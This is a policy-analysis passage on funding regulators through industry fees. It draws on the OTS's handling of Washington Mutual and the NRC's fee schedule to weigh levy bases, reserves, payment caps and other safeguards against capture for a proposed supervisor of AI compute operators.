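The documents also support explanations unrelated to fees. In 2005 the examiner in charge wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" because the bank had not yet lost much money. The OTS handbook allowed examiners to act before losses appeared, so he was applying a stricter test than his agency required. An examiner at an agency with no fees could make the same mistake.

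Comparisons with other banks weaken the case against fees. The OTS was also slow to act at IndyMac, a much smaller institution that would have paid far less in fees. The Federal Reserve does not depend on fees from the banks it examines, but it was slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank. Fees may have made the OTS more lenient toward Washington Mutual, but a supervisor can be too lenient even when it doesn't depend on fees.

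### How the nuclear industry pays its regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and recovers most of its budget through fees on a fairly small number of licensees. Congress gave it $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The law excludes $152.6 million of this from fee recovery, including money for homeland security and international work. After small billing adjustments, the NRC has to collect $818.8 million in fees, or 84 percent of its budget.

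Licensees and applicants pay in two ways. They pay for work on their own cases, such as inspections and license reviews, mostly at $337 an hour. The NRC expects to raise $188.2 million this way. Annual fees cover the remaining $630.6 million, and 95 operating reactors pay most of it:

annual fee = $527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors ≈ $5.554 million per reactor

A single reactor's annual fee is less than 1 percent of what the NRC collects, but a company that owned 20 reactors would pay about $111 million in annual fees, or 14 percent of the total. Washington Mutual paid about the same share of the OTS budget.

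The company would still have less influence over the NRC's budget than Washington Mutual could have had over the OTS's. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the NRC then sets its fees to recover that amount. If one reactor closed and the amount to recover stayed the same, the fee for each of the other 94 would rise by about $59,000. Keeping a licensee happy does not bring the NRC more money, and the owner of a commercial power reactor cannot simply move to a more lenient supervisor.

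The arrangement leaves the NRC open to influence by politicians. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed limits on the fees it charges for work that applicants request. The limits it adopted took effect in August 2026 and cover reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. The NRC expects them to make costs predictable and encourage efficiency. But once the fees for a difficult review reach the limit, the applicant stops paying, and managers may feel pressure to finish.

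The NRC also expected to lose about 121 of its 1,703 full-time positions for direct regulatory work, mainly because staff accepted offers to resign. Its overhead barely fell, so it had to recover nearly the same cost through fewer staff, and the hourly fee rose from $318 to $337. A licensee can therefore pay more per hour while the regulator has fewer people. The fee rule explains where the NRC's money comes from but contains no evidence about whether NRC inspectors are lenient.

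### Dividing the cost among ten compute operators

A compute supervisor would have far fewer payers than the OCC or the NRC. The table divides the plan's $46.2 million among operators in proportion to their shares of computing capacity. The shares are invented. The last column shows how many posts each payment would fund at $350,000 a post.

| Operator | Share of capacity | Yearly payment | Posts funded |
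|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 35% | $16.2 million | 46 |
| Second | 20% | $9.2 million | 26 |
| Third | 15% | $6.9 million | 20 |
| Fourth | 10% | $4.6 million | 13 |
| Other six together | 20% | $9.2 million | 26 |

If the largest operator left, the supervisor would lose the money for 46 of its 132 posts, but it would also have less work. Suppose the operator ran 12 of the 80 sites, had one of the four resident teams and accounted for a fifth of the work on customer screening. Its departure would free about 13 examiners, or 26 posts including trainees and support staff. The supervisor would still lack the money for about 20 posts, or roughly $7 million a year.

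The other nine operators could make up the shortfall, as the providers would under the European DORA rules. If costs did not fall, each of them would pay 54 percent more, and the second-largest operator's bill would rise from $9.2 million to $14.2 million. They would probably lobby for a smaller supervisor rather than pay more.

An operator cannot easily move a finished data center, but it can build the next one abroad. It could also sell its clusters. If another licensed operator bought them, the supervisor would lose no income but would depend even more on one company. A lower fee would be worth little to a company that spends billions of dollars on clusters, but the supervisor needs the money much more than the company does, so even a vague threat to leave could influence the supervisor's managers.

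### What to charge for

The levy could depend on accelerator capacity, electricity use or revenue. The table shows how each basis would divide a $10 million levy between two operators with identical accelerators. Operator A rents all its capacity to customers and runs an efficient site, which uses 1.2 times as much power as the computing equipment alone. Operator B uses its capacity only for its own models, and its ratio is 1.4.

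| Basis of the levy | Operator A pays | Operator B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator capacity | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Peak site power | $4.6 million | $5.4 million |
| Revenue from renting computing time | $10.0 million | Nothing |

Revenue from renting out computing time is the easiest to measure, because companies already have audited accounts. But it misses companies that train their own models, and a compute supervisor would especially want to examine those companies. A company that does both could also shift revenue between its subsidiaries. Using total revenue would avoid some of these problems, but the company would then pay fees on unrelated business such as phones, advertising or shopping.

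Electricity meter readings are harder to falsify than an inventory, and the utility has its own records. However, a site may generate some of its own power, and one meter may cover both accelerators and ordinary servers. Operator B pays more only because its site is less efficient. A fee based on electricity use therefore rewards saving energy, which may be desirable but has little to do with the cost of supervision. Newer chips also do more calculations with the same power, so an operator could greatly increase its capacity without paying more.

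Computing capacity is the basis for fees closest to what the supervisor examines, and examiners would have to check the chip inventory anyway. A flat fee per accelerator would be the same for an old chip as for a new one, which would encourage operators to buy fewer, more powerful chips. Weighting each chip by its peak performance avoids this, and American export rules already use such a measure.

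An operator could reduce its share of a capacity-based levy by hiding accelerators, but it would save very little. If the ten operators had five million similar accelerators in total, the levy would be $9.24 a year per accelerator, and hiding 5,000 would save $46,200. An operator hiding that many would almost certainly have a more important reason. Capacity weighted by performance still seems the best basis for the levy, with power readings as a check.

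The supervisor could also charge for part of its work by the hour, as the NRC does. The plan's 6,400 days of site visits, at eight hours a day, come to 51,200 hours. Billed at the NRC's rate of $337 an hour, they would bring in $17.3 million, or 37 percent of the budget. Operators that needed more examination would pay more. But hourly fees would also give operators a reason to dispute every extra day and the supervisor a reason to prolong its visits.

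### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard can work by preventing any one of the steps through which fees could lead to leniency, even if officials still care about money.

| Safeguard | How it weakens the argument | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rate set by statute | Officials cannot offer discounts | Operators lobby the legislature |
| Reserve | A departure does not force immediate cuts | Politicians take or drain the reserve |
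| Cap on one payer's share | No single firm pays for most of the staff | Smaller operators or taxpayers pay more |
| Collection by another body | The budget need not depend on who pays | Shortfalls may still reach the supervisor |
| No competing supervisor | Firms cannot shop for leniency | Nobody corrects a weak supervisor |
| Mixed funding | Neither industry nor politicians control all the money | Both can apply pressure |

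A fixed rate per accelerator would soon raise the wrong amount. If capacity doubled every year, income would rise from $46.2 million to $184.8 million in two years, and operators would have good grounds to demand a cut. The law could instead fix the formula for dividing the cost among operators, but someone would still have to decide the total, and if the supervisor's head did, operators would lobby the head. The law could also set a minimum budget that rises with the number of sites, so that neither the head nor the president could underfund the agency as easily as happened at the CFPB.

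The supervisor would need a reserve of $32.3 million to replace the largest operator's payments for two years without cutting staff. A 5 percent surcharge on every bill would take 14 years to raise that much, so the legislature would have to provide most of it at the start. The reserve would give the supervisor time to find other money, but would not reduce the supervisor's long-term dependence on a few payers.

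Capping each operator's payment at 20 percent of the budget would reduce that dependence. The largest operator would pay $9.2 million instead of $16.2 million, and its departure would remove the money for 26 posts instead of 46. If the eight smallest operators made up the difference in proportion to their capacity, each would pay a third more, although they did nothing to create the problem. An appropriation of $6.9 million could cover the difference instead. Taxpayers would then subsidize the supervision of the richest operator, but the public also benefits if that supervision is independent.

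If the Treasury collected the levy, the supervisor's managers would not have to chase an operator for money while examining it. This would do little about the larger problem unless the Treasury also covered any shortfall in collections. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors changed several things at once, so it does not show whether changing the source of payment would be enough on its own.

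The most important safeguard is probably to deny operators a choice of supervisor, because switching is the easiest way for them to punish a strict one. Every large operator would need a national license and could not choose a state license or an industry body instead. The law should also cover foreign clusters owned by domestic companies, as far as the government can enforce it, or operators could escape supervision by building abroad.

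A second agency can still be useful if operators do not get to choose between the two. At Washington Mutual, the FDIC was pressing for a lower rating, but the OTS had kept the FDIC's examiner from seeing the bank's data. The second body for compute could have a legal right to enter any cluster, read the compute supervisor's findings and publish its disagreements. Taxpayers could fund it, at a small fraction of the supervisor's cost, so that an operator unhappy with its reports would have no fee to withhold.
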